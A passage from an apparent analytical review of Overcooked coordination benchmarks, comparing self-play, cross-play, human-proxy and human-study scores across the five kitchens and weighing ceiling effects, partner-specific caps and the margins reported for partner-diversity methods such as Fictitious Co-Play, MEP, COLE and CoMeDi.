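Zhao and colleagues saw a related problem in recordings of games with people. In Cramped Room, their self-play agents had learned to fetch a plate and collect the soup but not to carry onions to the pot. In Asymmetric Advantages, they filled the pot but never delivered. Such an agent can get a high score with a partner that does the other half of the work, but if a human partner wants to do the same half, the pair may deliver nothing.

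These are informal observations. Neither team counted how often the failures happened, and the agents in the demo were not the ten that averaged 257 with each other. Those ten never faced a partner that behaved like this, so their scores are no evidence that they would have coped with the plates, though they might have.

Gessler and colleagues accept that the original kitchens can still be demanding when partners vary more in skill and strategy than agents from a single training method do. The ceiling in Cramped Room depends on the partner as well as the kitchen. A new method could gain about one soup per episode when paired with another self-play agent from the same experiment, but with a person who leaves plates on the counters, an agent that kept cooking could score several soups more than one that stands in the corner.

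## How forced routes and roles shape scores in the other three kitchens

In Forced Coordination, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the self-play agents trained by Gessler and colleagues score 61 to 118 points lower when they play with each other than when they play with copies of themselves. State augmentation, which starts training episodes from situations that other agents created, recovers much of the difference.

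| Kitchen | Self-play | Cross-play | Gap | Augmented self-play | Augmented cross-play | Augmented gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 199 ± 1 | 138 ± 70 | 61 | 200 ± 2 | 193 ± 21 | 8 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 ± 8 | 96 ± 72 | 118 | 269 ± 44 | 198 ± 50 | 71 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 ± 14 | 59 ± 57 | 104 | 184 ± 15 | 140 ± 38 | 44 |

The standard deviations in cross-play are huge compared with those in Cramped Room. Some pairs of strangers do very well here and others fail.

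Part of the reason is that these maps restrict how two players can work together. If a map leaves only one route to a high score, that route is a forced strategy, and it can hide differences between training methods. However they trained, pairs that find the strategy play similarly and get similar scores, while pairs that miss it score close to zero. A better method then mainly changes how often pairs succeed and has little effect on the scores of successful pairs.

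### Forced Coordination

Because the counter separates the ingredients from the pots, every soup takes four handovers, three for onions and one for a dish. *MARS-RA* (2026) describes this as a dependency loop between isolated agents.

In Forced Coordination, neither player can make up for a partner who does nothing. Carroll and colleagues noticed that in most kitchens, an agent that trained with a competent model of human play from the start tended to let the model earn all the points. This didn't happen in Forced Coordination, because there was no reward until both players had learned their jobs.

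The map still lets players choose where on the counter to put things, in what order to pass them, and which pot to fill. Mismatched choices could be enough to make a partnership fail. If the right-hand player has only ever picked up onions from one spot, it may not react to an onion on the spot next to it.

In self-play, all ten agents score about 200, or ten soups. A rough count from the rules suggests that this is not the cap, despite the near-perfect agreement. Suppose the pair uses only one pot. After taking out a soup, the right-hand player needs at least two steps to turn and put it down or serve it. Each onion then takes at least four steps (turn to the counter, pick it up, turn to the pot, put it in), so the third goes in at step 14 at the earliest, and the next soup is ready at step 34. That allows at most 11 soups in 400 steps.

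With two pots, the player no longer has to wait for the cooking. Each soup takes nine interactions, each with a different tile from the one before, so it needs at least 18 steps including the turns. That would allow up to 22 soups, though the true cap must be lower because the player also has to walk. The ten agents are close to the limit for one pot and far below the limit for two, so they probably all settled on using a single pot. *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for testing coordination with new partners, mentions the long waiting times in this kitchen, which we would expect if a pair lets one soup cook before starting the next.

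In cross-play, the average falls to 138. The simplest explanation would be that every pairing either works perfectly or fails completely. With 199 points for a success and nothing for a failure, the success rate p would have to be 138/199, or 69%. The standard deviation would then be

199 × √(p(1 − p)) ≈ 92

The reported standard deviation is 70, so this all-or-nothing model can't be quite right, and some pairings must score in between. For example, if half the pairings scored 199, 35% scored 110 and 15% scored zero, the average would be 138 and the standard deviation 71. Other mixtures would fit too. Gessler and colleagues confirm that some pairings do as well as in self-play, while others average less than one delivery.

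Even a pairing's own score is an average over 500 episodes. A pair that scores 110 may deliver five or six soups every time, or it may deliver ten in just over half its games and get stuck at the start of the others. Slow play and unreliable play would need different remedies.

The overall mean doesn't show this. A method whose agents deliver three fewer soups with every unfamiliar partner would also average about 138, but none of its pairings would fail. Someone choosing an agent to work with the public might strongly prefer that method. A histogram of the pairings, or just the share that score below 20, would distinguish the two methods.

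Scores can also be low enough to cause a floor effect. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* reports tests of nine methods with unfamiliar AI partners, and none averages more than 65 points in Forced Coordination in either starting position. The ranking also depends heavily on the position, because the two positions involve different jobs. Agents from population-based training, in which a group of agents learn by playing with each other, average 21 points in the first position and 61 in the second, where they rank first of the nine methods. Fictitious Co-Play drops from 56 points in the first position to 19 in the second, where it ranks last. Standard deviations range from 17 to 42 points, so it would be unwise to read much into either ranking.

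### Coordination Ring

*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) describes the floor of this kitchen as a "single circle of free squares". The players have to travel the same way round to avoid blocking each other, but the map allows either direction.

Carroll and colleagues observed their self-play agents playing with people here. For each part of the task, an agent usually relied on movement in one direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, and it kept colliding with a person moving the other way until the person yielded. An agent trained with a model of human play was more flexible. It stuck to the shorter path when carrying a plate to collect a soup, but tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

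If five of the ten self-play agents went clockwise and five went anticlockwise, 40 of the 90 pairings between different agents would match and 50 would clash. If matching pairs scored 214, as in self-play, and clashing pairs scored zero, the cross-play average would be 95, close to the reported 96.

The model matches the reported mean almost perfectly, but that doesn't show it is right about individual pairs. It overestimates the spread, predicting a standard deviation of 106 when the reported one is 72. The same five-five split would fit both the mean and the standard deviation if matching pairs averaged about 177 and clashing pairs about 32, or one or two soups. These averages are closer to Gessler and colleagues' description, in which many pairings manage only a few deliveries. The split is a guess, though, because we don't know how many of their agents went each way.

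The other choice on this map is whether to use one pot or both. All ten ordinary self-play agents score between about 200 and 220 with their own copies. They are stuck in a local optimum, a way of playing that small changes make worse even though a very different way would be better. After state augmentation, only about half of the agents stay at that level, and some reach about 300, so the earlier scores were not a ceiling, though they again looked like one.

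The better strategy almost certainly uses the second pot. A score of 300 is 15 soups, one more than a single pot can produce in Cramped Room, where the onions are much closer to the pot. *MARS-RA* states that success in Coordination Ring depends on using both pots at once. The agents that Gessler and colleagues later trained with a different neural network all used both pots in Coordination Ring, which confirms that a pair can learn to do so. They are not direct evidence about the augmented agents, because they could see only part of the kitchen and started from random positions.

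As in Asymmetric Advantages, a new method could therefore gain 80 points or more by learning to use the second pot, without getting any better at working with unfamiliar partners.

### Counter Circuit

Counter Circuit forces routes and roles the least of the three because, as Li and colleagues note, it does not strictly require cooperation. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of tests for groups of agents, includes a scenario on this map in which the partner never moves and the agent must realise that it has to do everything itself. No agent could pass the same test in Forced Coordination.

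Players in Counter Circuit do much better if they pass onions across the central counter, but doing so takes more coordination. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, point out that players can hand onions over at many places along the counter and can circle it in either direction. The researchers trained agents on a huge variety of generated kitchens and tracked how well separately trained agents worked together. The agents improved more slowly in Counter Circuit than in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, where the tight space led them to cooperative strategies sooner.

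Greater freedom also leads to a wider range of self-play scores. Gessler and colleagues' agents average 163 with a standard deviation of 14, compared with a standard deviation of 1 in Forced Coordination. In the freer kitchen, two methods could differ in how well their successful pairs play, as well as in how many pairs succeed.

In cross-play, the average drops to 59. Some pairings score as well as in self-play, many score poorly and some fail completely. An average of 59 is about what one person could score alone, judging by the rescaled threshold of 60 that Carroll and colleagues used to discard bad recordings. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the second agent added little or nothing on average.

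A score of zero is also more surprising in Counter Circuit than in Forced Coordination, where one incompetent player is enough to cause it. In Counter Circuit, either player could have made a soup alone, so both must have failed to do it. Two agents might block each other for the whole episode, partly because the map's aisles are narrow. Or one might wait at the pot for onions that the other never passes, in which case the agents have created a dependence that the map did not require.

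### How much does poor state coverage explain?

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the gap between self-play and cross-play in Overcooked is largely due to poor state coverage rather than incompatible conventions.

Their case is strong in Forced Coordination, where augmentation cuts the gap from 61 points to 8 and eliminates the complete failures. The agents could already do their jobs and only needed training with a partner who acted slightly differently.

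In the other two kitchens, 71 and 44 points remain, and the answer depends on how we measure the improvement.

| Kitchen | Original gap | Fall in the gap | Rise in the cross-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 61 | 53 (87%) | 55 (90%) |
| Coordination Ring | 118 | 47 (40%) | 102 (86%) |
| Counter Circuit | 104 | 60 (58%) | 81 (78%) |

The percentages are shares of the original gap. In Coordination Ring, the cross-play score rose by 102 points, almost reaching the old self-play score. But the self-play score also rose by 55 points, so the gap shrank by less than half. The larger percentage includes gains from augmentation teaching the agents to cook faster, which has nothing to do with playing with strangers. The smaller percentage falls when an agent learns something new that it can only do with its own copy. "Largely" is a fair description of Forced Coordination on either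 measure, but of Coordination Ring only on the larger percentage.

The remaining 71 points don't have to come from clashing conventions either. Some of the augmented agents are better than others. Suppose that five of them score 313 with their own copies and five score 225, which matches the reported average and standard deviation. If a fast agent and a slow agent together score 225, and no agents clash, the cross-play average would be about 245, so differences in skill alone would produce a gap of 24 points. The agents may also still have gaps in coverage, because they practised from only a sample of the situations that could occur.

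There is also a problem in the other direction, because all ten agents practised from the same collection of saved situations. If most of the saved Coordination Ring games happened to run clockwise, all ten agents would have had more practice at continuing clockwise and might have drifted towards that convention without ever playing together. Some of the apparent improvement in coverage could then come from the agents sharing a convention. The researchers could check by counting how many agents travel in each direction before and after augmentation.

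The two explanations are also hard to separate in Coordination Ring. An agent that has practised from situations where its partner is coming the other way may learn to turn round. This can be accurately described as filling a gap in its state coverage or as learning to work with both conventions. Since both players can see the whole kitchen, an agent can watch where its partner is going and follow. Coordination is a separate problem only if that isn't enough, for example when both agents keep giving way to each other.

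The dispute dates from the game's introduction in 2019, when Carroll and colleagues considered whether training with a model of human play helped only because the model behaved more randomly and exposed the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, partly because their planner had the same trouble with the human model as the learned agents did. A planner can work out a route from any situation, so unfamiliar ones should not be a problem. It lost points because it planned for a partner that moves perfectly. This is good evidence that exposure to more situations isn't the full explanation when the partner plays like a person. It doesn't contradict the later result, which concerns partners that are all skilled agents from the same training method.

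They also proposed training a single agent on arbitrary kitchens, and Jha and colleagues have since done much the same. Their agents trained only with copies of themselves, on generated kitchens that excluded the original five. When agents that had trained separately in this way were paired in the original kitchens, they outscored agents that had trained there, including Fictitious Co-Play agents. This supports the view that wide experience matters more than varied partners. But in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, they also collided with human partners less often than the other agents did, and Jha and colleagues suggest they had learned a general norm of keeping out of the way. Such a norm is itself a convention that suits almost any partner. The experiment shows that variety in the kitchens can replace variety in the partners, but not whether the benefit comes from coverage or from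 better conventions.

A higher cross-play score in these kitchens therefore does not by itself show that a partner-diversity method produces more compatible conventions. In Counter Circuit, augmented self-play agents improved from 59 to 140 without training with any other partner. If a diversity method achieves a similar gain, the varied partners may have helped only by leading the agent into more situations. A fair test would train augmented self-play agents in the same software for the same number of steps, and credit the diversity method only with any gain beyond theirs. This comparison is demanding because the augmented agents practise in situations that their test partners created.

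Even a gain beyond that baseline could be misleading if every training run of a method happened to learn the same convention, such as "always rotate clockwise". To guard against this, Jha and colleagues also paired agents from different training methods. In Coordination Ring, researchers could go further by pairing each agent with partners known to travel clockwise and with partners known to travel counterclockwise, then reporting the two scores separately.

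## How a weak or adaptive partner limits what any method can score

The cap of 280 points in Cramped Room assumes two perfect players, but in a test with unfamiliar partners, a new method controls only one player. If the other player is slow or gets stuck, no method can reach 280. The partner-specific cap is the highest score any agent could reach with a given partner, which is the score of the best response to that partner.

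A bad partner lowers the cap more in some kitchens than in others. In Cramped Room, a perfect cook can still earn the solo score of 200 points if their partner never moves from square 1. If the partner stays on square 2 instead, nobody else can reach the pot, and the cap is zero. In Forced Coordination, the cap is zero wherever a motionless partner stands.

### A partner who is slow with onions

A less extreme partner can hide the difference between two methods. Suppose the left-hand player in Forced Coordination takes 10 steps to pass each onion or dish. A soup needs three onions and a dish, so this partner can supply enough for one soup every 40 steps. A partner that takes twice as long per onion but is just as quick with dishes can supply enough for one every 70 steps.

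Suppose two methods produce agents for the right-hand side. One agent needs 30 steps of its own work per soup, and the other needs 60. The table gives approximate results for 400 steps, allowing time for the last soup to cook.

| Agent | With the ordinary partner | With the slow partner |
|---|---|---|
| 30 steps of work per soup | 9 soups, 180 points | 5 soups, 100 points |
| 60 steps of work per soup | 6 soups, 120 points | 5 soups, 100 points |

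With the ordinary partner, the faster agent scores 60 points more than the other agent. With the slow partner, both agents spend part of the game waiting for onions, and they tie at 100, the highest score possible with that partner. The tie looks like a ceiling effect, although the kitchen would allow a much higher score.

*Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* tests an agent, Albatross, with partners whose skill depends on a temperature setting, from 0 for random play to 10 for nearly perfect play. Albatross learned to respond to partners at every setting. When it had the partner's true temperature, its score approached that of two skilled partners playing together as the temperature rose, except in Asymmetric Advantages, where training had not fully converged.

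Albatross outscored every rival method when paired with a human proxy, except in Forced Coordination. The researchers note that the weaker player limits the score there because the two players have separate jobs.

### How Carroll and colleagues built their human proxy

In many of these tests, the partner is a proxy, a model that stands in for a person, so its weaknesses affect every method's score. For each kitchen, Carroll and colleagues had two sets of recordings of human play, and they trained five clones on each set, using different seeds. They then chose the training partner and the proxy by hand so that the proxy scored slightly higher. They reasoned that a model usually plays a little worse than the person it imitates, so the training partner should play a little worse than the proxy.

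The choice of partner from the five candidates helps determine the highest score any method can reach with that partner. A different choice could have given every method a better or worse partner, and we don't know how much the margins would have changed.

The clones chose their actions from a hand-designed summary of the kitchen, which included the relative positions of the nearest onion, dish and pot. They had no memory, so they couldn't learn a partner's habits during a game. They also tended to get stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into each other, so Carroll and colleagues made a clone take a random action after three or more steps in the same position.

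When paired with themselves, most of the clones scored about as well as an average person in Cramped Room, Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring, but significantly worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Carroll and colleagues don't explain why. They had the fewest recordings for those two kitchens, but Counter Circuit's 15 games were only one fewer than Cramped Room's 16.

A more likely cause is that the people in the recordings spent much of their time standing still. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* reports that 58% of the recorded actions are "do nothing" and that clones trained on them stay in one place most of the time. The paper suggests that the game ran too fast for people to react at every step. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) supports this, reporting that people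 typically take only three or four actions in the time an agent takes ten.

A clone that stands still does the most damage when the agent is waiting for something from it. In Cramped Room, the agent can carry on alone if the clone is out of the way. In Forced Coordination, all cooking stops until the clone passes an onion, and in Counter Circuit the pair loses the benefit of passing food across the counter. The rule against getting stuck probably also helps less in these two kitchens, because one random move can separate two players who are blocking each other, but passing an onion takes several correct actions in a row.

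Carroll and colleagues found that the clones predicted real people's actions reasonably well. But a model could predict 58% of the recorded actions correctly by always guessing that the player stays still, so the clones' accuracy doesn't make them good stand-ins for people.

To deal with this problem, PECAN, another partner-diversity method, later removed the proxy's option of standing still, and Albatross did the same. A proxy that always tries to act is a different partner from the one in the 2019 tests and probably limits scores to a different maximum. Two papers can therefore both report scores "with a human proxy" in the same kitchen without having used comparable partners.

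### The gold standard as an estimate of the cap

Carroll and colleagues trained a "gold standard" agent directly with the proxy. Its score is an estimate of the highest score any method could reach with that partner.

The estimate lets us divide an agent's loss with the proxy into two parts. Let S be a self-play agent, H the human proxy and G the gold-standard agent:

J(S, S) − J(S, H) = [J(S, S) − J(G, H)] + [J(G, H) − J(S, H)]

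Suppose a self-play agent scores 200 with its copy and 100 with the proxy, while the gold standard is 150. A better method could recover only about 50 of the 100 lost points, because the other 50 reflect the proxy's weakness. Comparing the agent's score with 200 would overestimate its headroom by a factor of two.

Carroll and colleagues report their scores in bar charts without printed values, so the order of the methods is clearer than the gaps between them. The gold standard is generally lower than the scores self-play agents get with copies of themselves. The agent trained with the other clone, which we can call the human-aware agent, scores below the gold standard. The clone itself tends to come next when it plays with the proxy, and agents from self-play and population-based training struggle to match even the clone.

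The remaining gap between the human-aware agent and the gold standard arises because the agent was trained with one clone and tested with another that behaves differently.

We can learn more from this comparison in some kitchens than in others. The last column of the table summarizes explanations that Carroll and colleagues offer as speculation.

| Kitchen | Two clones playing together | The human-aware agent |
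|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | About as good as an average person | Trained well, with a good model of people |
| Asymmetric Advantages | About as good as an average person | Trained well in one starting position, but left most of the work to its partner in the other |
| Coordination Ring | About as good as an average person | Trained well, with a good model of people |
| Forced Coordination | Significantly worse | Learned to expect the wrong behavior from people |
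| Counter Circuit | Significantly worse | Learned to expect the wrong behavior from people |

In the first three kitchens, the gold standard is a reasonable guide to how much an agent could score with an average person. In the other two, it mostly indicates what an agent could score with an unusually poor player, so a method that comes close to it may still have a lot to gain with real people.

The gold standard may also be too low in the kitchens where the partner is weakest. Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, and *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* reports that ineffective partners in Forced Coordination make rewards too rare for good training. The Albatross agent had a similar problem there. In the other four kitchens, it scored best with a roughly correct estimate of the human clone's skill, but in Forced Coordination it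 did better when the estimate was too high, so the response it had learned for such a weak partner was clearly not the best one.

A partner's cap is at least the best score that any agent has reached with that partner, so we can set a lower bound on it without training a best response. Sarkar and colleagues paired their agents with two of Carroll and colleagues' trained agents. In Asymmetric Advantages, CoMeDi averaged 5.27 soups with the population-trained partner and self-play averaged 2.51. With the human-aware partner, self-play did better, averaging 4.52 soups to CoMeDi's 2.94, so CoMeDi scored at least 1.58 soups below that partner's cap.

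Sarkar and colleagues think that some agents' conventions happened to match the partner's. An agent tested with only one partner can thus score well by luck. Some later tests use many partners and divide each score by the score of a trained best response to that partner.

### Real headroom in Asymmetric Advantages

Asymmetric Advantages looks saturated when self-play agents play each other, because they score no lower with agents they didn't train with, even if they all ignore one of the two pots.

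Carroll and colleagues found that their self-play agents used only the top pot, while people used both. An agent would wait for the person to deliver a soup from the top pot when the person had gone to fill the bottom one. The human-aware agent learned to use either pot, depending on the situation.

These agents could have scored higher with people. They lost soups because they didn't respond to what their partner was doing, which is the failure that coordination tests are meant to detect. Pairing them with another self-play agent wouldn't have exposed it, because both agents would have gone to the top pot.

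A pair with an imperfect partner can score higher than a self-play pair. In one of the two starting positions, the human-aware agent and the proxy scored more together than two self-play agents did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the proxy's role in that pairing is hard to learn through reinforcement learning. The self-play score is not a safe upper limit for a pair that includes a human or a human proxy.

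### Sixty people, each with one type of agent

Carroll and colleagues also recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played with only one type of agent, produced by self-play, population-based training or human-aware training. Everyone played one 400-step game in each of the five kitchens, in the same order.

The human-aware agent outscored both of the others in three kitchens and about matched the better of them in the other two. In some cases, it also scored significantly more with people than people scored with each other, so the scores of human pairs aren't an upper limit on what an agent can score with a human partner either.

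The researchers used an analysis of variance, which compares differences between groups with variation within them, and found that the type of agent had a significant overall effect (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the agents were equally good. In follow-up comparisons, the human-aware agent beat self-play (p = .01) and population-based training (p < .01).

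Carroll and colleagues looked through the recordings and excluded 41 games from those results, 15 with the population-based training agent, 11 with the self-play agent and 15 with the human-aware agent. Some games were broken, such as those in which the person did nothing. In others, the person made no real effort to cook and instead got in the agent's way or watched how it reacted. The researchers suspect that these participants were trying to find out what would make the agent fail, since they knew they were playing with an AI.

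When the researchers put the uncooperative games back, the human-aware agent's advantage over self-play just missed the usual significance threshold (p = .06). Its advantage over population-based training remained significant (p < .01). Carroll and colleagues also report p < .01 for the overall effect in this analysis, but their statistic, F(2,250) = 4.10, corresponds to a p-value of about .018.

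The average scores stayed mostly similar but became less certain, so the change from .01 to .06 doesn't mean that the advantage disappeared. We should expect this from the partner-specific cap, because a person who stands in front of the only pot prevents any agent from scoring. Such games add low scores to all three groups and make any real difference harder to detect.

Excluding the participants who misbehaved is reasonable if the goal is to measure cooperation with people who want to cooperate. But some of them may have started to misbehave because their agent was stuck or annoying, and excluding them would then make a bad agent look better than it was. The evidence that human-aware training beats self-play is therefore moderate, and depends partly on a judgment the researchers made after seeing the games.

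### People make up for an agent's faults

The human-aware agent's advantage was smaller with real people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learn how an agent behaves and adjust to it, which the proxy can't do.

In their Cramped Room example, agents from self-play and population-based training always went right and then down to the serving area after taking a soup from the pot, even if a person was blocking the way. People could work this out and keep the top right corner clear. The pair then stopped losing time, although the agent was as inflexible as before.

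When people adapt to their partner, they help the worst agents most. They have little to correct in an agent that already moves out of the way, but can deliver many more soups by working around one that keeps trying to walk through them. This brings the scores closer together even though the agents haven't changed. A small margin in a human study may therefore mean that people did extra work to make up for the weaker agent. The score doesn't measure that effort, so researchers often ask participants how frustrating or helpful each agent was.

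Adaptation doesn't always raise the score, though. In a study described in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people who played repeatedly with a trained agent gradually delivered a larger share of the soups themselves, but the total stayed about the same. Pairs of people improved over the same period. We can't tell from the study whether people would have helped a worse agent more, so Carroll and colleagues' explanation remains plausible but untested.

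The agents can't make full use of human adaptation either. The human-aware agent trained with a clone that never adjusted to it, so it couldn't learn that a person might adapt. Two players who both adapt could score more than an agent that treats its partner as fixed, so the score ceiling with a real person may be higher than any test with a clone indicates.

### The CoMeDi study and its expert cook

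Sarkar and colleagues tested CoMeDi with 25 paid participants, who played 40-second games in Cramped Room and then in Coordination Ring. In each kitchen, a participant played two games alone and then two with each of four agents, in random order. Comparing the agents' scores with the same person removes much of the variation caused by differences in human skill. Zhang and colleagues also had each participant play with every agent in their later study of 73 people.

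As reference points for each kitchen, the study gives the average score of a person cooking alone and the average score of people paired with an expert human player who had practised adapting to different styles. The expert played in person with eight people who were not among the 25, after those eight had played with all the agents.

The table compares CoMeDi with a plain self-play agent and two agents trained on other populations, by average number of soups per game. One of the two uses ADAP, which rewards a population for choosing different actions in the same situations. The other, XP, uses CoMeDi's population method without the safeguard against sabotage.

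| Partner | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| XP | 2.48 | 4.28 |
| ADAP | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| Self-play | 2.08 | 3.68 |
| Expert human | 3.25 | Shown only on a chart |

The solo scores also appear only as lines on the charts.

In Coordination Ring, CoMeDi beat every other agent (p < .001). It led self-play by 1.6 soups, or 32 points at 20 points per soup, which is a large difference in a game this short. CoMeDi was also the only agent to outscore the expert, by 0.43 soups. This result is much less certain, with p = .045 and only eight people in the expert's group. Those eight also played under different conditions and had more practice, which should have helped the expert.

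The expert's average is a realistic target, but people can score more with a suitable partner, as they did with CoMeDi. The best convention in CoMeDi's training population averaged 5.99 soups with its own copy in Coordination Ring, so the kitchen allows about 2.3 more soups than CoMeDi scored with people. The data don't show how many of those extra soups are possible with a human partner.

In Cramped Room, both CoMeDi and XP significantly outscored the expert, but this is probably weaker evidence about coordination. The games appear to have lasted 200 steps, because Sarkar and colleagues collected their training data in stretches of that length and the best agents in their populations averaged 5.98 soups, just below the 200-step cap of six. By the earlier count for this kitchen, one perfect cook could deliver five soups in that time while the partner stood aside. That is more than CoMeDi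 and its human partners averaged together. One participant remarked that the agent could probably have earned the same 100 points by itself.

Sarkar and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify which of the eight conventions in CoMeDi's population matched situations from its games with people in Coordination Ring. For 20 of the 25 people, the most common match was the first convention, which is the same as plain self-play.

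Yet the self-play agent had the lowest average score in that kitchen. If most people were willing to follow its convention, a clash of conventions can't fully explain its poor results. It may have failed whenever a person briefly did something unexpected, as an agent with poor state coverage would. The evidence is indirect, because the classifier used games with CoMeDi, and people may have behaved differently with the self-play agent.

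## The margins that diversity methods have reported

Researchers who propose a partner-diversity method usually compare it with plain self-play and with an earlier diversity method. Beating self-play suggests that varied partners help, while beating another diversity method suggests that the new way of producing variety works better, which is harder to establish. Papers often average both results over all the kitchens and put them in one chart, so it is easy to miss that the two margins differ in size and come from different kitchens.

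### The first results, from 2021

When Strouse and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play, they compared it with three methods that don't aim for variety: self-play, a population of 32 agents that learn together, and training with a model of human play. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play delivered more soups than agents trained with any of the other three in every kitchen, whether the partner was a human proxy, an unfamiliar self-play agent or an untrained agent. The scores for individual kitchens appear only in charts.

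The printed figures compare versions of Fictitious Co-Play by soups per 540-step episode, averaged over the five kitchens. The ± is the standard deviation over five seeds.

| Training population | With the human proxy | With an untrained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.6 ± 0.5 | 8.6 ± 0.2 |
| Standard, with varied neural networks | 9.9 ± 0.6 | 8.4 ± 0.4 |
| Fully trained partners only | 4.7 ± 0.4 | 1.0 ± 0.1 |

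Leaving out the untrained and half-trained partners lowers the score with the proxy by 5.9 soups, so variety in skill matters a great deal. Varying the networks changes the average by 0.7 soups, or about half a soup in 400 steps. Strouse and colleagues treat the versions with and without varied networks as equally good.

More surprisingly, the last column shows that the standard agent delivers 8.6 soups with an untrained agent, which acts more or less at random. That is only two fewer than with the human proxy. Much of the advantage of Fictitious Co-Play therefore seems to be an ability to keep cooking whatever the partner does. This is useful, but it is a different skill from working out a partner's plan and fitting in with it.

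Strouse and colleagues also recruited 114 people, who each played 20 games of 300 steps. Pairs with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soups than pairs with any other agent (p < .001 for each comparison). These scores also appear only in charts, but the payments allow a rough estimate. Participants earned 10 cents per soup and received an average bonus of $6.74. If the bonus covered every soup the pair delivered, that is about 67 soups in 20 games, or 3.4 per game, averaged over all agents and kitchens. A perfect pair could deliver nine or ten soups in 300 steps in Cramped Room, so a ceiling was not keeping the agents' scores close together.

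Part of the lead probably came from kitchens with two pots. In those kitchens, people and Fictitious Co-Play agents divided their cooking almost evenly between the pots, while the other agents strongly preferred one. Cramped Room has only one pot, so how agents divided their cooking could not have contributed to the lead there.

Zhao and colleagues then compared diversity methods, pairing each agent with the human proxy for 400 steps and using five seeds. Maximum Entropy Population had the highest average in all five kitchens, ahead of TrajeDi and Fictitious Co-Play. The charts again give no exact values. It is also unclear whether the error bars show standard errors, as labelled in the captions, or standard deviations, which the appendix mentions and which are more than twice as large with five seeds.

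The version of Fictitious Co-Play in this test also had a smaller population than the original, with 10 agents instead of 32. Strouse and colleagues had tested different population sizes with their own human proxy and found averages of 9.1 soups with 8 agents, 10.2 with 16 and 10.6 with 32. If the same pattern held in Zhao and colleagues' software, the smaller population would have lowered Fictitious Co-Play's score by between 6 and 22 points per 400 steps.

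Zhao and colleagues present the small populations as a strength of their method, which needed only five agents to beat ten. That is a fair point about efficiency, but it doesn't show which method is better when each has a large enough population.

In tests with people, Maximum Entropy Population had the highest average score over the five kitchens, about the same as pairs of people. However, the scores for self-play and population-based training were ones that Carroll and colleagues had collected in 2019. The procedure was the same but the participants were different, so the lead over self-play may partly reflect who took part. The comparison with TrajeDi and Fictitious Co-Play doesn't have this problem.

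### Margins kitchen by kitchen

Later papers report enough figures to compare methods in individual kitchens. The next table converts their margins into soups per episode, at 20 points per soup, and averages the two starting positions where the source reports both. A positive number means the first method scored more. The percentages for Cramped Room give the margin as a share of the gap between the losing method's score and the cap, which is 14 soups (280 points) for 400 steps or six soups for 200 steps. No exact cap is available for the other kitchens.

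| Comparison | Partner | Steps; seeds; meaning of ± | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantages | Coordination Ring | Forced Coordination | Counter Circuit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE over self-play | Trained agents | About 400; best models; no ± | 2.4 (41%) | 3.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Fictitious Co-Play over self-play | Trained agents | Same test | 2.1 (36%) | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
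| Maximum Entropy Population over self-play | Trained agents | Same test | 1.6 (27%) | 3.6 | −0.4 | −1.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| CoMeDi over self-play | 25 people | About 200 | 1.0 (45%) | | 1.6 | | | 1.3 |
| COLE over Fictitious Co-Play | Trained agents | About 400; best models; no ± | 0.3 (8%) | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| COLE over Maximum Entropy Population | Trained agents | Same test | 0.8 (19%) | −0.1 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
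| Maximum Entropy Population over Fictitious Co-Play | Trained agents | Same test | −0.5 | 0.4 | −1.0 | −1.2 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Maximum Entropy Population over Fictitious Co-Play | Human proxy | 400; 5; standard deviation | | 0.2 | 0.1 | | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play over Fictitious Co-Play | Human proxy | Same test | | 0.8 | 0.0 | | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Hidden-Utility Self-Play over Maximum Entropy Population | Human proxy | Same test | | 0.6 | −0.1 | | −0.1 | 0.1 |
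| Maximum Entropy Population over TrajeDi | Human proxy | Same test | | 0.3 | 0.8 | | 2.7 | 1.3 |

The results with trained agents come from Li and colleagues, who paired each method's agent with the agents from all the other methods. The human-proxy results come from the study that introduced Hidden-Utility Self-Play, and the CoMeDi results come from Sarkar and colleagues' games with people.

### Diversity methods against self-play

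COLE beat self-play in every kitchen. In Cramped Room, it gained 2.4 soups, about two-fifths of the available headroom. That share is large for a kitchen where ceiling effects are a concern, but it depends on how poorly the self-play agent scores. Li and colleagues' self-play agent averaged 166 points there when paired with agents trained by other methods. Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents averaged 257 when paired with each other, and a baseline that high would have left COLE at most 23 points to gain.

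Fictitious Co-Play and Maximum Entropy Population led self-play by an average of 1.0 and 0.8 soups, respectively, in the same test. Those leads came from Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, where both methods were far ahead. In the other three kitchens combined, both scored slightly less than self-play.

We would expect the opposite if the two methods were mainly better at coordinating, because Gessler and colleagues' agents had trouble with strangers only in those three kitchens. Someone who saw only the five-kitchen average could reasonably conclude that both methods had helped with this problem, but in this test they had not.

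Population-based training doesn't reward variety, but it averaged 133 points over the five kitchens, compared with 126 for Fictitious Co-Play, 123 for Maximum Entropy Population and 107 for self-play. Only COLE did better, with 150.

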